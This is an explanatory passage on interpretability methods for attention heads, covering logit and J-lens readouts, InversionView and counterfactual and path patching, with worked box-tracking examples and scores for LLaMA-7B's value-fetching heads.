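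Anthropic's work of November 2026 applies the J-lens to MLP neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds some multiple of one fixed vector, so a single readout of that vector covers every prompt. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A head has no such fixed vector because its output depends on what it reads, so a researcher would have to repeat the readout on every prompt.

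How much the correction helps is not settled. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the J-lens's errors to positions that add noise to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it would apply to a head's output in the same way.

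The choice of lens probably matters little for late heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, and that the logit lens is useful in practice even earlier. The logit lens is a reasonable default for heads near the output, such as GPT-2's name movers, but it is a poor basis for ruling out an early head.

### Decoding a head's output into prompts

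All these lenses produce single tokens, which limits them when a head carries a count or a position. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead look for the inputs that would give almost the same output. If the head's output changes with the name but barely changes with the rest of the sentence, it encodes the name.

They record the head's output on a prompt and train a small model, the decoder, to generate other inputs that might produce a similar vector. They run the original model on each suggestion, measure how far the new vector is from the old one, and keep the inputs within a chosen distance $\epsilon$:

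$$\{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $z$ is the recorded output, $f(x)$ is the output on input $x$, and $D$ is a measure of distance. The output encodes whatever the surviving inputs have in common. Checking every generated input with the original model keeps the decoder's bad guesses out of the set. The decoder could still miss a whole class of inputs, which would make the output seem more specific than it is.

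Huang and colleagues applied this method to head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. For a prompt whose right answer was "Justin", Justin was the recipient in every surviving sentence. This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' projection, but the method doesn't assume that the head writes in the unembedding's directions.

On the box prompts, the method should separate two kinds of head that the logit lens may not distinguish. If a head fetches "apple" in a form hidden from the logit lens, the surviving prompts would all have an apple in the queried box, wherever it appears in the list. If the head passes on the address instead, the object would vary but its place in the list would stay the same.

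The token a head attends to can be a poor guide to the information it copies, as in a small transformer that Huang and colleagues trained to count letters. Given a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model has to output how often the letter after the bar occurs before it, in this case 8. In the second layer, the head at the colon attends only to the letter after the bar, but it fetches the letter's count and largely drops its identity. When the letter was "g" and the count was three, strings with other letters, such as "c" and "m", and the same count produced nearly the same head output.

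The method takes more work than a matrix multiplication because it needs a trained decoder and the researcher has to choose a distance measure and $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ until the surviving inputs showed a coherent pattern, and they describe their results on factual recall as preliminary. The method also identifies what a vector contains, which may be more than the model uses. To check that the letter-counting model relied on the count, they replaced the head's output with its output on a string that differed by one character. This replacement alone accounted for the whole change in the model's answer.

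## Counterfactual patching: does the head's output decide the answer?

A head can attend to "apple" and write "apple" while the model gets its answer from somewhere else. To find out whether the answer depends on the head, the researcher has to change the head's output and see whether the answer changes. Counterfactual patching does this by replacing the head's output with the same head's output on a different prompt.

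Ablation is simpler than counterfactual patching, but it removes everything the head carries, so it can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect that the sentence is in English, is about the Colosseum and states a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. Counterfactual patching is also called activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing.

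### Running the patch

The test needs two prompts and three runs of the model, a design that *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For a single head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output at the final position.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the original prompt again. When the calculation reaches the head, replace its output at the final position with the stored one.
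4. Let every later layer recompute from the changed residual stream.
5. Compare the logits with those of step 2.

The patch replaces the head's output rather than adding to it. Everything before the head stays the same, as do the other heads in its layer. The vector can be stored before or after multiplication by $W_O$ with the same result, because $W_O$ is the same in both runs. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) stores it before the multiplication.

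### A pair of prompts with three possible answers

The original prompt is the running example, "The apple is in Box C, the cat is in Box D ...". The counterfactual prompt is "The cup is in Box D, the hat is in Box C. Box C contains the", and its correct answer is "hat". Both prompts end with the same question, but the correct object is listed first in the original and second in the counterfactual.

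If the patched head carries the value, it pushes the answer towards "hat". The original prompt doesn't contain that word, so it must have come from the patched vector.

If the head carries address information, patching in its output from the counterfactual run pushes the answer towards "cat". That output amounts to "second in the list", and a later value-fetching head in the original run uses it to pick the second object there, which is the cat. Patching LLaMA-7B's Position Transmitters pushed that model towards "cross" in the same way.

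The answer stays "apple" if the head is irrelevant, but also if the head carries only information that the two prompts share. For example, a head that carried only the letter of the box being asked about would look irrelevant here, because both prompts ask about Box C.

The choice of counterfactual therefore determines what the test can detect. The table shows which answer each kind of head would favor under four counterfactuals, with the original prompt held fixed. These predictions are for a model that finds objects by their place in the list, as LLaMA-7B does.

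| Counterfactual prompt | Its right answer | Head carrying the value | Head carrying the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box C, the cat is in Box D. Box C contains the | hat | hat | apple |
| The apple is in Box C, the cat is in Box D. Box D contains the | cat | cat | cat |
| The cat is in Box D, the apple is in Box C. Box C contains the | apple | apple | cat |
| The cup is in Box D, the hat is in Box C. Box C contains the | hat | hat | cat |

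Changing only the object's name can't reveal address heads, as the top row shows. The right object is first in the list in both prompts, so an address head's output is nearly the same in both runs. Patching it therefore has almost no effect, just as with an irrelevant head. Changing only the question affects both address heads and value-carrying heads but can't tell them apart, and reversing the facts makes a value-carrying head look irrelevant. The last pair is the only one where patching each kind of head leads to a different answer.

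For this reason, Prakash and colleagues used several prompt pairs with the same original prompt. One pair exposed the Position Transmitters, and two others tested for the object and the box's label. In the object pair, the counterfactual question was about a box that held a cup, and the researchers counted how often the patched model output "cup". In the label pair, the counterfactual prompt described boxes A, B and C, but its question was about Box Y. If a head carried the letter Y, patching it would make the model output "pot", the object in Box Y in the original prompt.

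Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". They studied multiple-choice questions, where a model has to select an option and then produce its letter, so they swapped either the letter of the correct option or its content.

The choice of counterfactual can have a large effect on the result, even for well-studied heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for GPT-2 small's three name movers with two kinds of counterfactual. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, so that "John and Mary … John" became "John and Mary … Mary", patching found one of the three. When they replaced both names in the opening clause, almost every version of patching they tried found all three. A researcher using only the first kind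 would have concluded that two of the name movers hardly mattered.

### Scoring the change

The most direct score is the share of prompts on which the patch flips the answer to the one the hypothesis predicts. Researchers often call it interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{share flipped} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{y}^{\,\text{patched}}_i = a'_i\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\text{patched}}_i$ is the patched model's answer to prompt $i$, and $a'_i$ is the predicted answer, such as "hat" for a value-carrying head or "cat" for an address head.

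One head is seldom strong enough to flip an answer alone, so most studies also measure how far the logits move. Let $D$ be the logit of "hat" minus the logit of "apple". The change in logit difference is $D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{original}}$. Dividing it by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{counterfactual}} - D_{\text{original}}}.$$

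A score of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it moved the difference all the way to its value in the counterfactual run. The table shows these scores for two invented heads.

| Run | apple | cat | hat | Answer | $D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 9 | 4 | apple | −8 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 4 | 12 | hat | 8 | 1 |
| Patched, head P | 11 | 9 | 8 | apple | −3 | 0.31 |
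| Patched, head Q | 10 | 11 | 4 | cat | −6 | 0.13 |

Patching head P never flips the answer, so its share flipped is zero, but it produces nearly a third of the move towards "hat". Patching head Q flips the answer to "cat". Its recovery of 0.13 is misleading, because the logit difference rose only through a fall in the logit of "apple", while the logit of "hat" didn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can raise a logit difference this way, and they advise checking each answer's logit separately. For a pair like this one, that means reporting the logits of "apple", "cat" and "hat".

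They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Since the residual stream is a sum, a head can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but how much this changes a probability depends on the values of all the logits. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If the three objects above were the whole vocabulary, head P's large push would raise the probability of "hat" only from 0.03% to 4%.

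Measuring probability can also miss heads that suppress the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda patched outputs from the normal prompt into the changed prompt, the normal prompt's answer started with an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of GPT-2 small's two name-suppressing heads lowered it by 0.022, which was within the normal spread across heads, but the logit difference did detect that head.

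### Necessary or sufficient

Many papers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, and patch in either direction. "Noising" puts the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the head's normal output to answer correctly. "Denoising" puts the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether that output is enough to restore the correct answer.

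Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head breaks the completion, but denoising it doesn't restore the answer, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still missing. Denoising the neuron does restore it. The pattern reverses when either of two heads could supply the answer alone, because noising one leaves the answer intact, while denoising either one restores it.

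In the box example, both prompts are well formed and have their own right answers, so one patch gives evidence about both necessity and sufficiency. A fall in "apple" suggests that the head's original output was needed, and a rise in "hat" suggests that its counterfactual output is enough to produce a different answer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large drop in the original answer's lead as a sign of necessity, and *PatchLens* describes a shift towards the other prompt's answer as a sign of sufficiency.

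The reverse test, which patches the outputs from the apple prompt into the hat prompt, is also worth running. A value-carrying head should push the answer towards "apple", while an address head should push it towards "cup", the first object in the hat prompt's list.

If patching in a late head's output flips the answer to "hat", that output is sufficient to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the head identified the correct object by itself. Earlier heads in the counterfactual run had already identified the object before the late head wrote "hat", and the patched output depends on their computation.

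### Total effect and direct effect

An ordinary patch measures the head's total effect, including the changes it causes in later heads, because later layers recompute their outputs. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect along chosen routes only. To measure the direct route from a head to the logits, the researcher changes that head's output and keeps every other head's output fixed at its value from the original run. The change can then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

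A head that carries the value should have a direct effect close to its total effect, while an address head should have a direct effect near zero. Ordinary patching of an address head pushes the answer towards "cat" only because a later head attends to a different object, and path patching holds that later head fixed. A large total effect with no direct effect is therefore typical of a head that affects the answer through other heads.

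This direct effect differs slightly from direct logit attribution, which also leaves out the MLPs. If a head writes the value in a form that a later MLP has to convert, path patching can detect the value when the logit-lens readout cannot.

A path can also end at a particular later head. To test whether head 1 affects head 2's query, the researcher patches head 1, holds the other heads fixed, and records head 2's resulting query. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, replacing only that query and recomputing everything that depends on it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a general way to state and test claims about which parts of a network produce a behavior.

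Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace GPT-2 small's calculation backwards, patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found four, which keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name.

Prakash and colleagues found the heads for the box task in the same way, with 300 prompts. Their counterfactuals randomised the objects, labels and question together. This can reveal heads of every kind but not what information each one carries, so the researchers then needed their three narrower pairs.

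Path patching takes far more computation than the attention test or the readout, because each candidate path needs its own runs. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), a path-patching search on Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 768 heads, took about 16 hours on one high-end processor.

### Pointers and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found both informative outcomes of the box example in one experiment in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believes a container holds. In their example, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The counterfactual story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its right answer was "tea",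 the first drink.

They patched the whole residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, in 80 such pairs. Patching a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either prompt. Patching a layer after 56 changed the answer to "tea". So the final position first held the answer's place in the story and later held the answer itself, and the model retrieved the answer somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

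The paper calls this pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first drink". One copy, the address, sits at the drink's position next to the payload, which is the word the model will need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the final position. There it forms a head's query, while the address forms the key. When the two match, the head attends to the drink and its OV circuit copies the payload to the final position. This is what a value-fetching head does. Layer-by-layer patching shows the layers where it happens, but identifying the heads requires patching them individually.

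*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) reports the same sequence in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model. Each image was a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question had the form "What is the letter inside the star?". The researchers built each pair so that each of five possible results would produce a different letter: the patch could have no effect, or it could carry over the counterfactual's answer, the panel containing that answer, the shape the question asked about, or the arrangement of the shapes. Patching the residual stream at the final position had no effect up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29 it carried over the panel, and from layer 30 it carried over the letter in at least 95% of cases.

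### Patching part of a head

Patching the head's whole output mixes the effects of where the head attended and what information was there. Replacing only one part of the head's calculation separates these effects. The table shows this for a value-fetching head in the original prompt, again with the cup-and-hat prompt as the counterfactual.

| Part taken from the counterfactual run | What the head then does | Answer favored |
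|---|---|---|
| Query | looks for the second object in the original | cat |
| Keys | still looks for the first object, and finds it in the same place | apple |
| Attention pattern | reads the original's second object | cat |
| Value vectors | attends to the first position, where the counterfactual has the cup | cup |
| Whole output | writes what it found in the counterfactual | hat |

For the value vectors, the head keeps its own attention weights and reads different content. The rule in Gandikota and colleagues can be written in the notation used so far as

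$$h_n^{\text{patched}} = h_n + \sum_{j \in S} A_{n,j}\, W_O W_V \left(x_j^{\text{cf}} - x_j\right),$$

where $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the vector at position $j$ in the counterfactual run, and $S$ is the set of positions whose content the researcher wants to change.

Their results closely parallel two of the rows. They found 32 "gaze heads" that read letters from the image. When they patched these heads' queries, the model gave the letter in the counterfactual's panel of the original image in 74.0% of cases, which corresponds to "cat". When they patched the image's value vectors, it gave the letter in the original's panel of the counterfactual image in 93.7% of cases, which corresponds to "cup".

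Key patches have an effect when the two prompts differ in what the keys represent. The model determines which panel to read when it processes an earlier token, the name of the shape. When eight heads at that token used the counterfactual image's keys, 83.1% of the time the model read the panel that held the correct shape in the counterfactual image.

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value vectors. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set, so changing a stored key would affect all four. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by recalculating attention scores only for the head under test.

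Oh and Demberg patched attention patterns in a version of the box task where the contents change. In the prompt, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the items of Box S and Box R, then asked what Box R contains. The right answer is "sock". Path patching followed by pruning narrowed Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads to a circuit of 38. With all other heads set to their average outputs, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

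They then patched each group's attention pattern at the final position from a counterfactual run into the original run, in 300 pairs. In one set of pairs, the counterfactual's answer was in a different place, so its attention pattern should redirect the lookup to the rabbit. Patching in the pattern of a group they call the dereferencer raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In the content control, the counterfactual had new objects, including an egg, but the answer stayed in the same place, and the same group's pattern raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26.

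The low figure for "egg" is reassuring but expected, because the patch changes only the attention weights and the original prompt doesn't contain the word "egg" for the heads to copy. The figure of 6.79 is what shows that the answer depends on where these heads attend.

Counterfactual patching doesn't show whether the heads return the object or pass on its address. Redirecting a value-fetching head makes it copy "rabbit", while redirecting an address head makes a later head copy "rabbit", and both raise the same logit. For the group Oh and Demberg call answer retrievers, the redirected pattern raised the logit for "rabbit" by 2.17 and lowered the logit for "egg" by 0.29. They suggest that this group may also help with routing, but a group of value-fetching heads should give the same result.

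In their other models, patching the answer retrievers' attention raised "egg" and lowered "rabbit". The researchers take this as evidence that these heads retrieve the object, but the result is puzzling because the patch changes only attention weights and the original prompt has no "egg" to retrieve.

A finer experiment on the dereferencer changed only one direction within its queries and keys. Oh and Demberg averaged these vectors over 100 prompts with random words, which left mostly the identity of the box-and-object pair. Shifting the query from one pair's average towards another's moved the new answer's lead over the old one by 4.25, and shifting the keys of the box and object tokens moved it by 3.51. If the head works by matching queries to keys, the effects should cancel out when both are shifted. The attention returned almost to normal, but the lead still moved by 1.57, compared with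 0.48 for a shift in a random direction.

Shifting only the keys of the box tokens moved the heads' attention strongly towards the other pair but changed the lead by just 0.04. A large change in attention can therefore have little effect on the answer if it falls on the wrong tokens.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) applied the same idea to the residual stream. In texts that give several facts about each person, they found a small set of directions that encode which person and which relation a word belongs to. Shifting a vector along these directions lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer at the new location. Disturbing the vector along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

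### Controls

Corresponding tokens should occupy the same positions in the two prompts. If "apple" were one token and its replacement two, every later token would shift by one position, and the patch would include the effect of that shift as well as the information under test. Alignment matters even more for query, key and attention patches, because they rely on each position playing the same role in both prompts. In the image task, the two questions differed in only one token, the name of the shape.

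The model should also answer both prompts correctly before any patch. If it answers "cup" to the counterfactual prompt, a patch that carries over that wrong answer won't push the answer to the original prompt towards "hat", and the head will look weaker than it is.

A large effect needs a baseline for comparison, because replacing any part of a network may disturb its answer. The usual baseline is to patch the same number of random heads from the same layers. In the test of the gaze heads' query patch, patching random heads moved the answer to the predicted letter in 0.0% of cases. In *The Key Handoff* (2026), the chosen set of eight heads had a larger effect than all 63 random sets of eight, which gives a p-value of 1 in 64. When one head is compared with the rest of its 32-head layer, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 32.

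A head should be scored on different prompts from those used to find it, because picking the strongest of a thousand heads on one set of prompts favors heads that happened to do well on that set. Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to keep, and reported results on 500 more.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* controls for content by repeating the patch from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, so any effect that persists can't depend on particular words. In the box task, a researcher could replace "hat" with "key" in the counterfactual. An address head should still push the answer towards "cat", while a value-carrying head should now push it towards "key". Methods being compared should use the same pairs of prompts and counterfactuals, which is why the benchmark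 in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes the counterfactual for every prompt.

Some early studies added random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second prompt. The noise removes the information, but it also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small's name movers. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With a matched prompt, they behaved the same way with the names' roles swapped. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

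The damage from the noise also made the patch less effective. Restoring the output of the heads that direct the name movers brought back the full logit difference with matched prompts (a normalised recovery of 1.04), but only about half with noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend matched prompts when the wording allows them. A noisy prompt also has no right answer of its own, so it can't give the three-way result of the box example, where "hat", "cat" and "apple" each point to a different role for the head.

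## The results expected of a value-fetching head, and what real heads showed

A head that fetches a fact from the prompt should pass all three tests. Its largest attention weight should usually fall on the value token, the value should rank at or near the top of the logit-lens readout, and patching should push the model towards the counterfactual prompt's value. In published scores for the forty LLaMA-7B heads that researchers call value fetchers, only twelve heads attend most to the right object on more than half of the prompts. Five of the others usually write the name of a wrong object.

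### Where the predictions come from

The first half of the definition of a value-fetching head is that it attends to the position holding the answer. If we assume the answer is still at its own token, the head's largest attention weight should be on that token, which is "apple" in the running example.

The readout prediction follows from the claim that the head copies the answer's identity to the final position. This prediction is weaker for heads in the middle layers, because later layers may still have to decode their output. A head near the end of the model has few later layers to do that, so it has to raise the logit of "apple" mostly through its direct contribution.

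The patching prediction follows from the other two. On the cup-and-hat counterfactual, a value fetcher attends to "hat" and writes "hat". If we ignore the later layers, patching in that output changes the logit of any word $w$ by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_w \approx \frac{\tilde{u}_w \cdot \left(h_n^{\text{cf}} - h_n\right)}{r},$$

where $h_n^{\text{cf}}$ is the head's output in the counterfactual run, and $\tilde{u}_w$ and $r$ are the unembedding vector and the scale from the logit-lens readout. Suppose the head adds 2 to "apple" and nothing to "hat" in the original run, and the reverse in the counterfactual run. The patch then lowers "apple" by 2, raises "hat" by 2 and leaves "cat" alone. A pair of readouts therefore gives a forecast of the patching result. If the measured result is very different, later layers must be responding to the change.

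The tests should also agree on individual prompts. A value-fetching head should write the right object on nearly the same prompts where it attends to that object. When it attends to a wrong object, it should write that object's name. Similar overall rates don't guarantee this agreement, because a head could attend to the right object on 70% of prompts and write it on 70%, but do both on as few as 40%.

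### What counts as a high score

On 500 seven-box prompts, an attention score clearly above 17% beats chance, which shows that the head favors the right object. One would want a score well over 50% before saying that the head's role in this task is to fetch the value.

Even a perfect value fetcher might not score close to 100%, because it depends on other heads for the address. LLaMA-7B answers 66% of the seven-box prompts correctly. If every mistake came from a wrong address, a head that always followed the address would attend to the right object on only 66% of prompts. It helps to compute the score separately for the prompts the model answers correctly.

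A head whose logit-lens readout ranks the value first in the whole vocabulary on 30% of prompts is far above chance, but it still fails on the other 70%. On those prompts, the head may be inactive if it writes nothing recognisable, but if it writes a wrong object, it is pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

Patching has no natural threshold, because the effect of one head depends on how many others contribute. Suppose "apple" leads "hat" by 8 in the original run, "hat" leads by 8 in the counterfactual run, and forty heads contribute equally to the difference. Each head then accounts for 16 / 40 = 0.4, a normalised recovery of 0.025. Patching any one of them leaves "apple" ahead by 7.6, and the answer changes only when 21 are patched. The share of answers flipped would be zero for every head, although together they determine the answer. A single head's effect should therefore be compared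 with those of other heads in nearby layers, and its direction matters more than its size.

The direction of a patching effect can also mislead without a control. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads that seemed to select an arithmetic operation. In one Qwen model, a head in the first layer mattered for sums with clock times, and restoring its normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Moving those activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, as expected if the head carried the operation. But a control patch from a prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader than the operation.

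The same kind of control works for a value fetcher, although Quirke's heads compute rather than fetch. The prompt "The apple is in Box C, the hat is in Box D. Box C contains the" mentions a hat, but the right answer is still "apple". Patching a value fetcher's output from this prompt into the original should barely change anything. If the patch raises "hat" as much as the real counterfactual did, the head carries information about which objects the prompt mentions, not which one is the answer.

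### Four invented heads

The table gives invented scores for four heads on seven-box prompts. The counterfactual prompts use new objects and put the correct object at a different position in the list. The last three columns show the average change in a logit after patching the head.

| Invented head | Top-attention accuracy | Value ranked first in readout | Original value ("apple") | Counterfactual value ("hat") | Original object in the counterfactual's place ("cat") |
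|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetcher | 85% | 80% | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Address head | 2% | 0% | −1.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Value suppressor | 80% | 0% | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Value fetcher with a backup | 85% | 80% | −0.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

The value fetcher's scores support the claims that the head reads the value, writes it and contributes to the model's answer. They don't show that it does this alone.

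The address head lowers "apple" more than any other head in the table, but the other columns rule it out as a value fetcher. It hardly ever attends to the value, never writes it, and pushes the model towards an object that was already in the original prompt. Its scores support the claim that the model uses it to find the answer. A researcher who ranked heads only by how much they lower "apple" could mistake it for the most important value fetcher.

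Judged by attention alone, the suppressor looks like a value fetcher. It reads the value's identity but lowers that value's logit, so the value comes near the bottom of the readout and replacing the head's output helps the right answer. The two name-suppressing heads of GPT-2 small behave this way. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the copy score, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model hedge, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes.

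The last head fetches the value, but the model can do without it. When the patch removes "apple", later heads write more of it, so its logit hardly falls. The logit of "hat" still rises by the full amount, because the later heads read the original prompt, which doesn't mention a hat. These scores support the claims about reading and writing, and they show that the head's output is enough to move the answer. GPT-2 small has similar backup heads, which don't normally copy the right name to the output but start to when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

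### How LLaMA-7B's value fetchers got their name

Prakash and colleagues found the value fetchers by path patching, starting with each head's direct effect on the logits. The score was the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of −0.05 means the right answer lost a twentieth of its probability. The 50 heads with the most negative scores formed the first group, and they attended mainly to the right object. Three more rounds of the same search added 40 places for heads that feed the first group, directly or through each other.

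The next step was to drop heads that weren't needed. So many heads did the same job that removing one at a time might not show an effect. Disabling a whole group and adding one head back would also have failed, because no single head could make up for the rest. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested each head with up to 30% of its group disabled, and dropped it if it added less than 1% to performance. Forty of the first 50 remained. The full circuit, with 72 places, was right on 66% of prompts when every head outside it gave only its average output. The intact model also scores 66%, while random circuits of the same size scored close to zero.

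So far, nothing showed that the forty heads carried the object's identity. Prakash and colleagues tested this with the prompt pairs that separate object, label and position. They used an optimiser and 1,000 training examples to choose the heads that, when patched together, best pushed the model towards the counterfactual's object, and it chose all forty. They then patched all forty together on 500 new examples, and repeated this ten times with different samples. The group mainly carried over the object, so they named its members value fetchers.

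The optimiser weighed a penalty of 0.01 for each patched head against the logit of the target word, so a head could be included even if it added only slightly more than 0.01 to that logit. The name describes what the forty heads do together and is not a finding about each head.

The value-fetching description has strong support for the group as a whole. Disabling all forty heads cut the full model's accuracy from 66% to 19%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing. Disabling them in the isolated circuit cut accuracy to zero. The gap between 19% and zero suggests that some heads outside the circuit can also fetch objects, and Prakash and colleagues mention such backups as a possible reason.

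Another experiment used Goat-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on arithmetic. It gets 82% of the box prompts right. Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts and put the outputs of Goat-7B's value fetchers into LLaMA-7B. This was enough to raise LLaMA-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's level.

The role also appears in other models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced four similar groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B. Some objects were in the opening description, and others were introduced later by sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In both cases, a group of late heads attended to the right object and raised its logit. In CodeLlama-13B, the two cases shared more heads in this group than in any other, while the early groups hardly overlapped. The model seems to use different heads to register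 the two kinds of sentence, but many of the same heads to fetch the object.

### An AI agent takes a second look

Haklay and colleagues returned to the LLaMA-7B circuit in March 2026. Four of the five people behind the original study also worked on this one. They wanted to know whether an AI agent could interpret a known circuit by working out what each component does.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Haklay and colleagues gave it components from six published circuits, one at a time, including 64 heads from the box task. For each component, the agent received 20 prompts, along with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of them. It proposed several explanations, designed experiments to choose between them, read the results and tried again. Its instructions required patching experiments before it settled on an answer. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2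 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which published role best matched the agent's description.

The agent tested head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover and one of the best-known copying heads in the field. It found that the head typically put 0.70 to 0.95 of its attention on the recipient's name and that a logit lens on the head's output gave that name a probability close to 1, so the head clearly passed both tests. Ablating the head lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16. The patching result was doubtful. The agent concluded that patching didn't transfer specific names and that the head encodes structure more than identity, but its patching tool reported changes in probability, and one head's contribution to a new name's probability can be hard to see on that scale.

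In the box task, the agent described several value fetchers in ways that didn't fit the published role. So did a simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments. These mismatches are more informative than agreement would have been, because Claude could have produced the expected answer from the prompt alone but often didn't. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the box circuit without giving it any data, it said it had no confirmed information about such a circuit, but correctly guessed that late heads attend to the object's sentence from the final position and copy the object. The descriptions that didn't fit could still have been wrong, so Haklay and colleagues tested the heads themselves.

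### Three tests on forty heads

They ran three analyses on all forty value fetchers, with 500 examples of the box task:

1. **Attention:** how often the head's largest attention weight fell on the right object. A value fetcher should score high.
2. **Logit lens:** how often the top word in the readout was a *wrong* object from the prompt. A value fetcher should score low.
3. **Patching:** how often replacing the head's activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt *raised* the probability of the right object by at least 1%. A value fetcher should score low here too, because replacing it should hurt the right answer.

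The table gives all the results as percentages of the 500 examples. Head 15.13 is head 13 of layer 15.

| Head | Attention on right object | Wrong object first | Patch helps right object | Head | Attention on right object | Wrong object first | Patch helps right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.13 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 19.26 | 42 | 23 | 9 |
| 15.2 | 65 | 4 | 10 | 19.30 | 72 | 16 | 10 |
| 15.5 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 20.14 | 32 | 44 | 11 |
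| 15.6 | 75 | 11 | 12 | 20.29 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| 15.13 | 73 | 4 | 5 | 21.0 | 22 | 47 | 17 |
| 15.18 | 65 | 0 | 4 | 21.3 | 72 | 26 | 3 |
| 16.23 | 31 | 6 | 7 | 21.4 | 28 | 48 | 15 |
| 16.27 | 49 | 13 | 9 | 21.25 | 20 | 62 | 15 |
| 17.3 | 49 | 0 | 6 | 21.26 | 27 | 46 | 15 |
| 17.27 | 32 | 12 | 4 | 23.5 | 21 | 33 | 17 |
| 17.28 | 78 | 4 | 6 | 23.15 | 36 | 59 | 7 |
| 18.3 | 89 | 2 | 4 | 23.16 | 11 | 35 | 13 |
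| 18.6 | 51 | 19 | 9 | 23.17 | 15 | 23 | 12 |
| 18.8 | 72 | 23 | 9 | 23.19 | 23 | 48 | 15 |
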